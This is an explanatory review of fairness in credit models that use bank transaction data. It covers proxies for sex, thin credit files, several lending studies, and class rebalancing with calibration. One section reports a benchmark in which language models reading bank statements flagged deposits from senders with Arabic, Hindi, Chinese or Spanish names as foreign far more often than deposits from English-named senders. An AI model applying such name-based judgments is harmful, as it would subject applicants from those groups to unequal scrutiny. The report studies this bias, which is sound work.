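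| The Beneficiary | 29.1% | 100% | £187 | £1,298 | 1.1 |

Almost all the child benefit went to two segments, and the one with the larger payments was almost entirely female. People who receive child benefit also tend to spend more on groceries and children and to get less of their income from wages. The algorithm groups people who share these features, and most of them are mothers because child benefit goes mainly to women. A lender that offered this segment smaller loans or higher rates would be offering them almost entirely to women, and could not tell this from its list of inputs.

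The Beneficiary segment also shows that leaving out a revealing feature can do harm. Its members had an average disposable income of £824 a month, close to the £878 of the Financially Secure, but £677 of their income came from benefits. A lender that ignored benefits would calculate their disposable income as about £147 and would probably reject many of them as unable to afford a loan. Kim and colleagues say this could be indirect discrimination against women with children. So benefits probably belong in the income total even where the model should not include a separate flag for child benefit.

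### A lender that accepts one applicant in five

The evidence so far is about what a model could infer. To see what might happen to applicants, Kim and colleagues simulated a lender that accepts 20% of them (presented at a Frankfurt conference, December 2025; BIS, *Technological innovations in financial markets*, 2025). The lender ranks applicants by, for example, their predicted chance of having no returned direct debits, then accepts the top fifth. If outcomes were equal, it would accept 20% of every group, but Kim and colleagues found "substantial disparities for protected groups".

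The working paper *The Double-Edged Sword of Big Data and AI for the Disadvantaged* ranks applicants on two predicted signs of financial difficulty and, as lenders do, leaves protected characteristics out of the estimation. It reports that chances of acceptance still differed by group but gives no acceptance rates, so it does not show how large the gaps were.

A rough calculation shows that gaps in acceptance rates need not be small even where the correlations are. In the slides, the number of returned direct debits has a correlation of 0.088 with having a child and 0.041 with being a woman. If a lender's scores follow a bell curve and correlate equally strongly with these groups, a lender that accepts the top 20% would accept about 17% of applicants with children and 22% of those without, an adverse impact ratio of 0.77. It would accept about 19% of women and 22% of men, a ratio of 0.88.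 The gaps in the actual simulation could be larger or smaller, because a model's predictions can correlate with group membership more or less strongly than the outcome does.

The larger problem is that the simulation doesn't rank people by repayment, the outcome that matters to a lender. The applications were too recent for Kim and colleagues to observe it, and most of the signs of difficulty they used instead are weaker evidence than a returned direct debit. As they point out, a person with no overdraft might be worse off than one who uses theirs, if the bank had refused them one. Without repayment data, nobody can say whether the simulated lender was more likely to reject creditworthy applicants in one group than in another.

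It is also unclear whether the gaps come from proxies. Parents might have more returned payments simply because their budgets are tighter, in which case the feature would be measuring financial strain as intended. In the first version of the paper, the models of financial difficulty could use sex, but it ranked among the eight most important features for only one of the six outcomes, heavy gambling, where it came second with an importance of 0.045. For returned direct debits, the top eight included no protected characteristic. This suggests that sex adds little to the prediction of returned payments once the rest of the account is known, so a model without access to sex would gain little by inferring it from other features. The evidence is weak, though, because other features that reveal sex could have taken over its importance.

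Abildgren (2024), who discussed the working paper for Denmark's central bank, asked what data and research design could show causes as well as correlations. Comparing a blind model of default with an aware one would be enough to identify proxies, but the comparison requires repayment records that this lender did not yet have.

The result for sex is the best supported of these. The lender recorded sex independently of the account, the test used new people in a later period, and even plain logistic regression reached 0.832. The exact figure may not carry over to other lenders, because these applicants tended to have tighter budgets than average and child benefits were common among them. A bank with better-off customers would have fewer such payments to use as evidence. The data support the claim that a lender with these records can usually tell women from men without asking, which is weaker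 than Kim and colleagues' conclusion that blindness is "futile".

### Names on a bank statement

Some mortgage firms now also use language models to read bank statements directly and answer underwriters' questions about them. This exposes the models to information that numerical features leave out, such as the names of the people who send the applicant money.

Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MortarBench*, a benchmark for these mortgage assistants, tested how seven language models react to such names. The team came from Columbia University and Tidalwave, a firm that helped to fund the work. They inserted a deposit into a synthetic bank statement, changing only the sender's name, and asked the model which deposits could be of foreign origin. For each language they paired ten common first names with ten common surnames. Averaged over the seven models, the share of deposits marked as possibly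 foreign was:

| Sender's name | Marked as foreign |
|---|---|
| English | 15.7% |
| Spanish or French | 46.4% |
| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in Latin letters | 52.9% |
| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in its own script | 92.4% |

American statements normally print names in Latin letters, so the third row is probably a better guide to practice than the last. The models also differed a lot. GPT-5.5 marked no personal name in Latin letters as foreign, whatever its language, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked every Arabic, Hindi and Chinese name in either script, but also 40% of the English ones. With ten names per language, one name changes a model's figure by ten points, so only large differences mean much. Models released since then may behave differently.

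Some payment services also affected the models' answers. Toles and colleagues inserted transfers through informal networks such as *hawala*, which many low-income migrant workers use to send money home, and asked questions unrelated to foreign transactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro included these transfers in its answers 23 percentage points more often than transfers through formal services based outside the United States. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included them 7 points less often, so this pattern is much less consistent than the one for names.

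Such mistakes can carry over into a credit model if, for example, a lender uses the number of foreign deposits as a feature. At the average rates above, an applicant with ten deposits from people with English names would have one or two marked as foreign, while an applicant with identical finances but ten deposits from people with transliterated Arabic, Hindi or Chinese names would have about five. The experiment did not test the effect on lending decisions, but even a loan officer who makes the final decision might ask the second applicant for more paperwork.

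This bias has a different source from the proxies in a numerical model. A numerical model learns the weight of the supermarket in the earlier example from the lender's own loans, and the supermarket would lose that weight if the groups' default rates became equal. A language model learns to associate names with foreignness from its training text. It would mark the same deposits even if every group repaid equally well, and retraining the credit model on new loans would not change this.

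Numerical models and language models need different tests. Changing an applicant's recorded sex does nothing to a numerical model that doesn't use sex as an input, so an auditor has to look for proxies by measuring how features relate statistically to group membership. A language model takes the sender's name as input, so an auditor can change the name, keep everything else the same and see whether the answer changes. This test is closer to one for disparate treatment, although the name belongs to the sender and the applicant would bear any harm.

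As a partial fix, Toles and colleagues had each model rate its confidence in every transaction it picked, from 1 to 5, and kept only the 5s. This cut the average gap between English and non-English personal names from 58.3 to 33.1 percentage points. For company names, the gap grew for two of the seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6. A lender could hide senders' names from the model before it looks for foreign deposits, but that would not work for questions that depend on the name, such as whether a wage payment came from the employer on the application.

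## Whether transaction data widens or narrows gaps in lending

A lender whose data reveal that an applicant is a woman will not necessarily treat her worse. Without bank records, it would probably judge her on a credit bureau file, which also has faults. The practical question is whether adding bank records to the usual data widens or narrows the gaps between groups.

Transaction data could plausibly widen or narrow gaps in lending. It could widen them because finer data gives a model more ways to reconstruct protected characteristics, through the proxies and triangulation described above, and nobody can check thousands of features by hand. But credit bureau files are often noisy or thin (a thin file lists two or fewer credit accounts), especially for poorer and minority applicants. Bank records could supply what these files lack and let lenders approve more applicants with such files.

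### The thin-file argument

Zhao and Cochran estimate that about 69 million American adults, or 27%, have a thin credit file or none. A thin file mostly hurts good borrowers, because the model cannot tell them apart from bad ones. Suppose 100 applicants have files that look the same, but 80 have a true default risk of 2% and 20 have a risk of 27%. The model assigns each of them the average risk of 7%, so a lender that only accepts risks below 6% refuses everyone. If bank records separate the two groups, the 80 lower-risk applicants get loans.

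The same improvement can also reduce approvals. If the twenty riskier applicants had a risk of 17%, the average would be 5%, and the lender would approve all 100 from the thin files alone. With bank records, it would reject those twenty. Better information therefore tends to raise approvals in a group whose average risk is above the lender's cutoff, and can lower them in a group whose average is below it.

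According to Zhao and Cochran's summary, Blattner and Nelson (2024) found that credit scores predict less well for low-income and minority borrowers, and attributed up to 70% of the difference to sparse and noisy records. Training a more powerful model on the same records helped only modestly, and adding payday loan records did little, though Blattner and Nelson thought bank data might be more informative.

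Zhao and Cochran estimate that lenders could use bank data to score 18 to 40 million American adults who have no credit score. Their range is based on an older estimate of 50 million unscored adults. With the revised figure of 32 million, similar reasoning gives roughly 15 to 26 million, depending on how many have no bank account. A score does not guarantee approval, so these figures are upper limits on how many people would benefit.

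### Four models of one Spanish lender

*Fair Models in Credit* (Kim, Lessmann and colleagues, 2023) compares models with and without bank data at a Spanish online lender that offers loans of up to €700. The data cover 129,457 borrowers between 2013 and 2019, about 35% of whom defaulted. About 2,900 of the 3,123 features for each borrower come from bank transactions, including counts of restaurant and hospital payments and the share of spending that goes on gambling. Three of the four researchers also wrote the British study of what bank accounts reveal.

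The researchers dropped near-duplicate and weak features, which left 376. They trained XGBoost on equal numbers of repaid and defaulted loans, then tested it on 38,837 other loans. The models did not use sex, age, marital status, single parenthood or number of children. The "traditional" model used the application form and the bureau file. The other models added bank transactions, data about the applicant's device (such as browser and screen resolution), or both.

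| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Share of applicants predicted to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 66.7% | 0.658 | 87% |
| Traditional + device | 67.2% | 0.675 | 84% |
| Traditional + bank transactions | 69.9% | 0.728 | 77% |
| All data | 70.4% | 0.733 | 76% |

The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores. Predicting that everyone will repay would be right 65% of the time, so the traditional model is barely useful, and bank data accounts for most of the improvement. Bank data also makes the model stricter, because the model then catches more of the people who will default.

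Kim and colleagues measured gaps between groups by the average odds difference. This takes the gap in the share of repayers the model would approve and the gap in the share of defaulters it would approve, and averages the two. They published the gaps for the all-data model and the amount by which each other model differed. Adding these together gives the following gaps in percentage points, where a minus sign means that the model would approve the first group less often than the second:

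| Groups compared | Traditional | + device | + bank | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | +6.5 | +6.0 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| Under 25 and older | −3.1 | −4.1 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| 1–2 children and none | −2.0 | −1.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| 3+ children and none | −2.3 | −2.8 | −2.3 | −3.1 |
| Single parents and everyone else | −2.6 | −2.7 | −3.3 | −2.6 |
| Single and married | −6.2 | −4.7 | −5.4 | −4.4 |
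| Divorced and married | −10.9 | −9.9 | −6.5 | −6.6 |

Adding bank transactions to traditional data narrowed five of the seven gaps. The gap for single parents grew slightly, and the gap for people with three or more children stayed the same. The researchers counted any gap within 10 points as fair, and only the traditional model's gap for divorced applicants exceeded that limit in this table. A stricter model has more room to treat groups differently, yet most gaps shrank while refusals rose from about 13% to 23% of applicants.

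Narrowing a gap doesn't always benefit the group regulators want to protect. The traditional model favoured women by 6.5 points, although women and men repaid at almost the same rate (65% and 64%). Using bank data removed most of that advantage.

Traditional data can also carry proxies. The lender's application data included both stated income and income per person, and dividing the first by the second gives household size. The study does not show whether the model used household size, but a lender that avoided bank records to keep family circumstances out of its model could easily include them through the application form.

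### Gaps that appear only in combined groups

So far each comparison has used one trait at a time. Kim and colleagues also looked at pairs of traits, and found much larger gaps among young people with families:

| Comparison, all-data model | Gap (points) | People in the first group |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 and older, everyone | +0.6 | 16,610 |
| Under 25 and older, no children | +2.3 | 15,143 |
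| Under 25 and older, 1–2 children | −12.1 | 1,431 |
| Under 25 and older, married | −15.1 | 583 |
| Single parents and others, under 25 | −12.1 | 1,168 |
| 3+ children and none, under 25 | −14.4 | 36 |

A check on age alone misses the large disadvantage of young parents because 91% of the under-25s have no children, and the model would approve those people slightly more often than older people without children. Their small advantage outweighs the young parents' disadvantage in the average, so an auditor who checked only age would conclude that the model treats young people well.

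Only about 11 of the 36 young people with three or more children would have been in the test data, so the gap for that group means very little. The results for young single parents and for young people with one or two children rest on roughly 350 and 430 people, which is enough to take seriously.

The published gap for single parents as a whole, −2.6 points, looks wrong, because the gap is −6.3 among women and −7.4 among men. Since the model would approve women and men at nearly the same rates, the overall gap should be close to −7. That gap would still have passed the researchers' 10-point rule for single traits, but by a much smaller margin, so combining traits revealed less new information about single parents than about age.

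It is harder to say whether the model treats young single parents unfairly. Of this group, 52% repaid, compared with 64% of other under-25s. As the worked example in the first section showed, a model that predicts risk correctly for both groups will refuse more of the good applicants in the group that defaults more. This harms young single parents who would have repaid but cannot get a loan, but it doesn't show that the model overstates the group's risk. Testing that would require checking calibration among young single parents specifically.

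Kim and colleagues ran the combined checks only on the all-data model, so the result does not show that bank data caused the gap. Young parents might have fared even worse under the traditional model.

### American borrowers, by income and race

Zhao and Cochran had a much larger sample of better-off borrowers, with 424,546 American loans. They simulated approvals on about a quarter of these loans (107,789), which they had kept out of training. The overall gain from bank data was small, as described earlier, but it went unevenly to different groups. These are approval rates for their logistic regression models when the lender accepts risks up to 3%:

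| Borrowers | Bureau data | Bureau + bank data | Bank data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up to $51,000 | 40.3% | 38.5% | 34.9% |
| Income above $51,000 | 69.9% | 70.8% | 74.7% |
| Black or Hispanic | 56.7% | 56.7% | 61.2% |
| White | 69.0% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

With logistic regression, adding bank data widened the gap between income groups from 29.6 to 32.3 points. The gap between white borrowers and Black or Hispanic borrowers barely changed, from 12.3 to 12.9 points. With XGBoost, adding bank data widened the income gap by 1.8 points and left the racial gap at about 11. Switching from logistic regression to XGBoost narrowed the racial gap by about a point, a larger change than adding bank data made.

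Differences in default rates may explain why lower-income borrowers lost out. Among people with no serious arrears on their bureau file, 1.95% of the lower-income group defaulted, compared with 0.66% of the rest. A bureau file has no consistent measure of income, so a model that uses only the file gives both groups similar scores. Bank records show the difference, and the lender then rates lower-income borrowers as riskier. Low income is usually not a protected characteristic, and it is directly relevant to repayment. But 17% of the Black and Hispanic borrowers in the sample were in the lower-income group, compared with 11% of the white borrowers, so a rule based on income affects Black and Hispanic borrowers more.

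Bank data improved the ranking of lower-income borrowers, raising the AUC from 0.818 to 0.822. It also reduced the share of eventual defaulters in this group who got loans from 6.7% to 5.6%. Only about 5% of the group defaulted, so this reduction accounts for less than a tenth of a point of the 1.8-point fall in approvals. Nearly all the extra people refused would have repaid, even though the model was more accurate. This is partly because any low cutoff excludes many good borrowers, since most people with a 5% risk of default repay.

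Other borrowers gained when bank data was added. Among people with recent serious arrears, approvals rose from 8.5% to 9.6% with logistic regression and from 13.1% to 15.0% with XGBoost. Their credit files are damaged, but their bank accounts may show that they have recovered.

Using bank data alone would have raised the approval rate for Black and Hispanic borrowers by 4.5 points and lowered it by 5.4 points for lower-income borrowers. However, the bank-only model ranked borrowers much less accurately (an AUC of 0.782 against 0.865), so Zhao and Cochran think lenders would be unlikely to use it for people with established credit histories.

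The racial comparison relies on race and ethnicity that the credit bureau inferred from names and location. The bureau estimates that these inferences are right 94% of the time, according to Zhao and Cochran. Random mistakes would make the measured gaps smaller than the real ones. The "white" group also includes people whom the bureau identified as Middle Eastern, and the comparison leaves out Asian borrowers.

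Two other studies by the same organisation examined lenders that already used bank data. FinRegLab's *The Use of Cash-Flow Data in Underwriting Credit* (2019) covered six: Accion, Brigit, Kabbage, LendUp, Oportun and Petal. According to Zhao and Cochran's summary, bank data predicted risk about equally well for borrowers who probably belonged to different demographic groups, and added information missing from bureau scores. The lenders also reached people and neighbourhoods that mainstream lenders often miss. FinRegLab (2025) studied over 38,000 small-business loans from two online lenders. Bank data improved predictions most for owners with low credit scores, especially if their businesses were young.

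These results support the thin-file argument on accuracy, but they are weaker evidence on access, because lenders that set out to serve people with poor credit files would probably have lent to some of them even without transaction data.

### Supermarket purchases and the accuracy gap

In *Properties of Alternative Data for Fairer Credit Risk Predictions*, Lee and Yang (2024) tested how adding each of 410 kinds of data changed the gap in a credit model's accuracy between men and women. They used the records of 30,005 credit card holders, 86% of them men, from a conglomerate in Asia and Africa that owns both the card issuer and a supermarket chain. Their basic XGBoost model used credit scores, income, employment and number of dependents, but not sex, and it ranked men more accurately than women (AUCs of 0.675 and 0.660). They then added spending on one product category, such as canned meat,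 retrained the model and measured the gap again, averaging over 1,500 random splits of the data.

About half the product categories narrowed the gap in how accurately the model ranked men and women, a quarter widened it, and the rest made no significant difference. Frozen nuggets and breaded meats widened it the most, by 70%. Bar soap reversed it, so that the model ranked women more accurately than men.

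How well a category predicted the customer's sex did not determine which way the gap moved. Feminine hygiene products and canned meat predicted sex about equally well, but feminine hygiene widened the gap and canned meat narrowed it. Lee and Yang attribute the difference to which sex's repayment the category helps to predict. Suppose heavy spending on cigarettes is a strong sign of default among women but means little among men. A model that isn't given the customer's sex learns an average of the two patterns, so it overstates the risk of men who smoke and understates the risk of women who do. If the purchases also reveal sex, the model can apply the women's pattern to women only. The stronger the proxy, the more the model can use any difference in how informative the data are for each sex, which can widen or narrow the gap.

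A proxy for sex can therefore make a model more accurate for women. In the cigarette example, the model uses the proxy to treat the same behaviour differently for each sex, whereas in the earlier supermarket example it used the proxy to assign one group's average risk to everyone who resembled its members.

Greater accuracy does not necessarily mean more loans for women. In this sample 9.7% of women defaulted, compared with 8.0% of men, so a model that ranked women's risk more accurately might refuse more of them. Lee and Yang deliberately measured predictions rather than lending decisions, which would depend on the issuer's cutoff. A lender would also use many categories together, and the effects of 410 separate additions do not show their combined effect.

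### Why the studies can disagree

In Spain, adding bank transactions raised the traditional model's AUC of 0.658 by 0.070. In the American sample, bureau data already gave an AUC of 0.865, and bank data added only 0.003. Bank records can only correct errors left by the existing data, so a Spanish lender making small loans has far more to gain from them than an American bank with two years of detailed history on each applicant.

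The studies also observe different people, nearly all of whom a lender had already approved, while the thin-file argument is mainly about people whom lenders turn down. Only about 3,000 people in Zhao and Cochran's sample, under 1%, had a credit score and two or fewer accounts, although they cite an estimate that 62 million American adults have thin files. They also removed 2,588 people who had no score. Their finding that bank data barely affects the racial gap is therefore good evidence about established borrowers but tells us little about newcomers to credit. The Spanish borrowers more closely resemble the people in the thin-file argument, because small online loans attract customers whom banks refuse, but that dataset also leaves out everyone the lender rejected.

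Finally, the studies measure different outcomes, which can move in opposite directions for the same people. Lower-income Americans became easier to rank but less likely to get a loan. Interest rates can also diverge as approvals rise. Fuster and colleagues' 2022 study of mortgages, which Zhao and Cochran also summarise, found that machine learning slightly raised acceptance rates for every group, and most for Black applicants. But it also spread predicted risks further apart, and Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white borrowers to receive a much lower predicted risk. When the lender priced loans by risk, the difference in interest rates between groups grew. That study used traditional mortgage data. Neither the Spanish study nor the American simulations estimated what borrowers would pay once a lender added bank records, so they don't rule out that a lender could narrow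 its approval gap with bank data and still charge the newly approved group more.

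## What rare defaults do to a model

The models built on the Spanish lender's data learned from equal numbers of repaid and defaulted loans, although only about 35% of the real loans defaulted. Defaults are much rarer at most lenders. About 2.2% of the American loans defaulted, and *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Chia, 2025) puts typical default rates in credit scoring below 10%. Chia adds that practitioners often balance the two classes one to one without evidence that it helps. Balancing shifts the model's scores away from actual default rates, and a lender that doesn't account for this can turn a small gap between groups into a large one.

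### Rare defaults, small groups and unequal risk

Suppose a lender made 10,000 loans and 400 defaulted. It has 24 repaid loans for every default, which is class imbalance. If 9,500 of the loans went to one group and 500 to another, the data also have group imbalance, but the default rate could still be 4% in both groups. If 370 loans in the larger group defaulted (3.9%) and 30 in the smaller one (6%), the groups would differ in risk as well.

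Any of these can occur without the others. In the example that introduced the fairness measures, the two groups were the same size and defaults were common, but a difference in default rates still brought the adverse impact ratio down to 0.75.

Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla (2022), in *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning*, call unfairness and class imbalance "two sides of the same coin" and argue for balancing both classes and groups before training. Balancing could plausibly help when the training data include too few people from one group. If a gap between groups comes from a real difference in default rates, balancing can remove the gap only by removing that difference from the training data.

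### The accuracy trap

If 400 of 10,000 borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 96% accurate but identifies none of the defaults. *Fair for a few* (Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with a synthetic bank fraud dataset of a million records, 1.1% of them fraudulent. Logistic regression and a random forest caught almost no fraud, and a support vector machine (which separates two classes by the widest possible margin) caught none, yet each was 99% accurate.

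Rare defaults cause trouble when software turns a predicted risk into a yes/no label, usually with a cutoff of 50%. When 4% of borrowers default, hardly any have a risk above 50%, so "will repay" is the best guess for almost everyone, even if the model estimates each person's risk exactly.

Rare defaults need not make the predicted risks less accurate. Logistic regression and XGBoost normally minimize the log loss, which is −ln(p) for a borrower who defaults and −ln(1 − p) for one who repays, where p is the predicted risk. This loss is proper, meaning that its average is lowest when the predicted risk equals the true one. For 100 similar borrowers of whom four default, the total loss is 16.8 if the model predicts 4%, 27.7 if it predicts 0.1% and 69.3 if it predicts 50%. A model that ignores the few defaults fits worse because each one it misses adds a large loss. The online credit-scoring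 chapter *Handling Imbalanced Data* points out that the AUC is unaffected too, because it compares one defaulter with one repayer at a time.

The lender needs a cutoff that reflects its costs. If it earns £100 on a repaid loan and loses £900 on a default, it breaks even at a default risk of 100 / (100 + 900) = 10%. If those amounts change, it can move the cutoff without retraining the model.

### Too few defaults in a small group

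Rare defaults harm a model by leaving it few examples to learn from. A group of 500 borrowers with a 4% default rate contains 20 defaults, but another 500 borrowers from the same population could produce 12 or 28. The lender's estimate of the small group's default rate is therefore uncertain by about 1.7 percentage points either way, compared with 0.4 points for the other 9,500 borrowers. The model also has only those 20 defaults from which to learn finer patterns, such as whether overdraft days mean the same thing in this group as elsewhere, so it will mostly apply the larger group's pattern to the smaller group.

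Decision trees are especially prone to noise when defaults are rare, because each final branch predicts the default rate among the borrowers who reach it. If four borrowers reach a branch and one defaults, the tree predicts 25%, even in a portfolio where only 2% default. Averaging many trees reduces this noise but does not remove it.

*Handling Imbalanced Data* advises lenders to look at the number of defaults before the ratio. It does not consider 10,000 defaults among 100,000 loans a real imbalance, and it warns that resampling may hurt when there are fewer than a few hundred defaults. The chapter applies this to whole portfolios, but the same reasoning holds within each group. The lender above has 380 defaults in its larger group and only 20 in its smaller one, and no resampling method can supply the missing data.

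### How lenders rebalance the training data

The simplest method, undersampling, drops repaid loans at random. To reach a one-to-one ratio, the lender keeps all 400 defaults and 400 of the 9,600 repaid loans. This leaves about 20 of the small group's 480 repaid loans, so the lender discards 96% of its data on borrowers in that group who repay.

With class weights, the lender keeps every loan but counts each default 24 times in the training loss. For a model trained with log loss, this has the same effect as including each default 24 times in the training data.

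The best-known method creates artificial defaults. SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) dates from 2002, and Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, count over 34,000 works that cite it. It works as follows:

1. Take a defaulted loan and find the five other defaulted loans most similar to it.
2. Pick one of the five at random.
3. Create a new default at a random point on the straight line between the two.

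Suppose one defaulter is overdrawn 12 days a month and spends £80 on gambling, and the chosen neighbour is overdrawn 16 days and spends £40. An artificial default a quarter of the way from the first to the second has 13 overdrawn days and £70 of gambling. To balance the portfolio above, the lender needs 9,200 artificial defaults, or 23 for each real one. A variant called ADASYN creates more artificial defaults around defaulters whose neighbours mostly repaid.

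Interpolation makes little sense for categories such as employed and unemployed, which have no values in between. SMOTE-NC, a version for mixed data, therefore gives the artificial borrower the most common category among the neighbours. This could be a problem for small groups. Only 20 of the 400 defaulters belong to the smaller group, so unless its bank records look quite different, most of their nearest neighbours will come from the larger group. The artificial defaults would then blend the two groups, and the model might miss whatever is distinctive about default in the smaller one.

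### Whether rebalancing improves the ranking

In theory, undersampling can help a model rank borrowers. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi show in *When is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?* that it widens the gaps between low risks. If the default rate is 4% and the classes are balanced one to one, true risks of 2% and 3% become scores of 33% and 43%, so an error of a given size is less likely to put the two borrowers in the wrong order. But training on 800 loans rather than 10,000 also makes the errors larger. Undersampling improves the ranking only where the wider gaps outweigh the larger errors, which depends on the model, the amount of data and the borrower's risk.

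In practice, the gains from resampling are mostly small. Intharah and colleagues found in their own tests that SMOTE made no difference to the AUC of random forests or gradient boosting (the family of methods that includes XGBoost). Choosing a better cutoff without resampling beat SMOTE on a measure that combines the share of each class the model labels correctly. Weaker methods can gain more. Intharah and colleagues summarise a 2019 benchmark by Kovács on 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of a decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881. Elkan's 2001 paper *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* had already argued that rebalancing has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision tree methods. In credit, *Addressing class imbalance in probability-of-default modeling* found on real mortgage data that resampling added little once the features were well designed.

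### Turning scores back into risks

Undersampling leaves a model that overstates everybody's risk, but a formula can correct it. Take a set of borrowers who look alike to the model and have a true default risk of p. Out of 100 of them, 100p default and 100(1 − p) repay. If the lender keeps every default and a random fraction b of the repaid loans, then 100p defaults and 100b(1 − p) repaid loans remain, and the model learns the score

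s = p / (p + b(1 − p))

The odds of default in the training data, s / (1 − s), are therefore 1/b times the true odds. Solving for p gives

true risk = b·s / (b·s + 1 − s)

With one-to-one sampling at a 4% default rate, b is 400 / 9,600 = 1/24. The scores then translate as follows:

| Model's score | True risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46% |
| 30% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 80% | 14.3% |
| 90% | 27.3% |

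Undersampling adds the same amount to every borrower's log-odds, here ln 24 = 3.18. If a logistic regression describes the data well and the lender has enough loans, this shift goes into the constant b₀ and the feature weights stay about the same. In that case undersampling neither creates nor removes proxies, since a feature that has weight because it stands in for group membership keeps about the same weight.

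The formula assumes that the lender dropped repaid loans at random and that the default rate has not changed since. It also requires b to be the same for everybody. Suppose the lender follows the advice to balance groups as well as classes, and equalizes the number of defaults and repayments within each of the groups with default rates of 3.9% and 6%. A score of 50% then means a risk of 3.9% in one group and 6% in the other. A lender with a blind model doesn't know which correction to apply to an applicant, so it would understate the riskier group's risk or overstate the safer group's.

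Even with a single b, the correction can go wrong for some models. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, trained random forests on undersampled records of wildfires in Alberta and corrected the scores with the formula. Technical settings that should not have mattered changed the predicted number of fires so much that the largest forecast was over 40% above the smallest. Part of the reason is that the formula magnifies small differences between high scores. In a simulation that kept 3% of the majority class, two forests gave top scores of 0.984 and 0.952, which the formula turned into risks of 65% and 37%. A lender using the same method could get quite different loss forecasts from two nearly identical models.

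The formula does not work for SMOTE, because SMOTE changes the distribution of defaulters' features as well as the number of defaulters. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested SMOTE and other methods on five public datasets, including a German credit dataset of 1,000 loans with a 30% default rate. Liu measured calibration error by sorting predictions into ten bands and averaging the gap between predicted and observed rates. On the German data, this error was 9.3 percentage points without resampling, 10.0 with SMOTE and 18.1 with undersampling, to which Liu had not applied the correction.

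SMOTE had little effect on calibration in any of Liu's five datasets, even one with 70 majority cases for every minority case. But Liu used only random forests and gradient boosting. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, describes earlier simulations in which logistic regression strongly overestimated the probability of the rare outcome after SMOTE and after simple over- or undersampling. A lender that uses a traditional logistic regression scorecard has more reason to worry about SMOTE than Liu's results suggest.

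Instead of using a formula, lenders can learn the correction from loans that were not used to train the model, with defaults at their natural rate. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from scores to outcomes, and isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls. Isotonic regression cut the error of Liu's SMOTE models on the German data from 10.0 to 4.3 points. But the curve has to have a suitable shape. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) conclude in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* that Platt scaling might be appropriate only if it would also have worked for the same model trained on all the data. A single curve also gives everyone with the same score the same estimated risk, so it cannot correct an error that affects one group more than another.

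### How an uncorrected score widens the gap

If a model's scores aren't corrected for resampling, the lender's effective cutoff changes without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose two groups of equal size apply for loans, and the log-odds of default in each are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is −3.9 in the safer group and −3.4 in the riskier one, which gives default rates of about 3.1% and 4.9%, or 4% overall. The model estimates everyone's risk exactly, apart from the effect of resampling.

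The lender means to accept risks up to 10%, which is a log-odds of −2.2. That is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean of the safer group and 1.2 above the mean of the riskier one, so it approves 95.6% and 88.5%. If it balances the training data one to one and applies the same 10% cutoff to the raw scores, it actually accepts only people with a true risk below 0.46%:

| Lender's rule | Highest true risk accepted | Approved, safer group | Approved, riskier group | Adverse impact ratio |
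|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% cutoff, correct risks | 10% | 95.6% | 88.5% | 0.93 |
| 50% cutoff, balanced data, uncorrected | 4% | 76.5% | 58.8% | 0.77 |
| 10% cutoff, balanced data, uncorrected | 0.46% | 7.0% | 2.4% | 0.34 |

The ratio falls because the cutoff has moved from the upper tail of the two curves to the lower one. Almost everyone in both groups has a risk below 10%, but few people have a risk below 0.46%, and the safer group has nearly three times as many of them.

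A lender would notice if it suddenly refused 95% of its applicants, but the effect of milder undersampling is easier to miss. If the lender keeps a quarter of the repaid loans, defaults make up 14% of the training data, and the 10% cutoff on predicted risk accepts only applicants whose actual risk is at most 2.7%. The lender would approve 62% of the safer group and 43% of the riskier one, a ratio of 0.68, and might attribute the low approval rate to a conservative model.

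The damage depends on how the lender sets its cutoff. Undersampling does not change the order of the true risks, so in this example a lender that accepts the best 92% of applicants would choose the same people with or without it. The gap widens only for a lender that treats the score as a probability, such as one that bases its cutoff on the profit and loss on each loan. If that lender also used the scores to set interest rates, it would overcharge everyone it approved.

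### Experiments on oversampling and group gaps

The same arithmetic makes the published experiments hard to interpret. If researchers compare models trained with and without oversampling, and label everyone who scores above 50% a defaulter, that cutoff sets a very different standard for each model. Any change in the gap between groups might come from the change in standard. Whether the gap widens or narrows can also depend on how it is measured. Between the first and last rows of the table above, the ratio of the groups' approval rates falls from 0.93 to 0.34, which is a wider gap, but the difference between those rates shrinks from 7.0 to 4.6 percentage points.

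Raimundo (2023) presented an early test in the workshop slides *Measuring fairness of synthetic minority oversampling on credit datasets*. The study used four public datasets, with 1,000 to 150,000 borrowers each and default rates between 6.7% and 30%. It combined SMOTE, ADASYN and two other SMOTE variants with logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost. Gender was an input, so these were aware models. Raimundo measured the difference between women's and men's approval rates, both overall and among people who repaid. Half of the experiments used a 50% cutoff, and half used the cutoff that best separated the two classes, which avoids part of the problem above. According to the workshop abstract, *Measuring fairness of synthetic oversampling on credit datasets*, oversampling affected both fairness and accuracy more in weak classifiers, and it could amplify or even create bias.

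Later results are mixed. In a University of Twente thesis, *Investigating the Impact of Synthetic Data Balancing Techniques on Fairness*, Tunc (2025) applied SMOTE and ADASYN to public credit data. Both methods modestly improved the predictions of logistic regression, barely changed those of XGBoost, and reduced the gaps between men and women.

Porphirio, dos Santos and colleagues, in *Analyzing Data Bias through Data Augmentation*, found that oversampling could widen the gap, though they were deliberately distorting the data. They used records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, 22% of whom defaulted, and gave the models sex, age, education and marital status. They oversampled only the defaults of single women with a high school education. The 21,000 training records included 154 of these defaults, and one version of the experiment raised that number to about 5,000.

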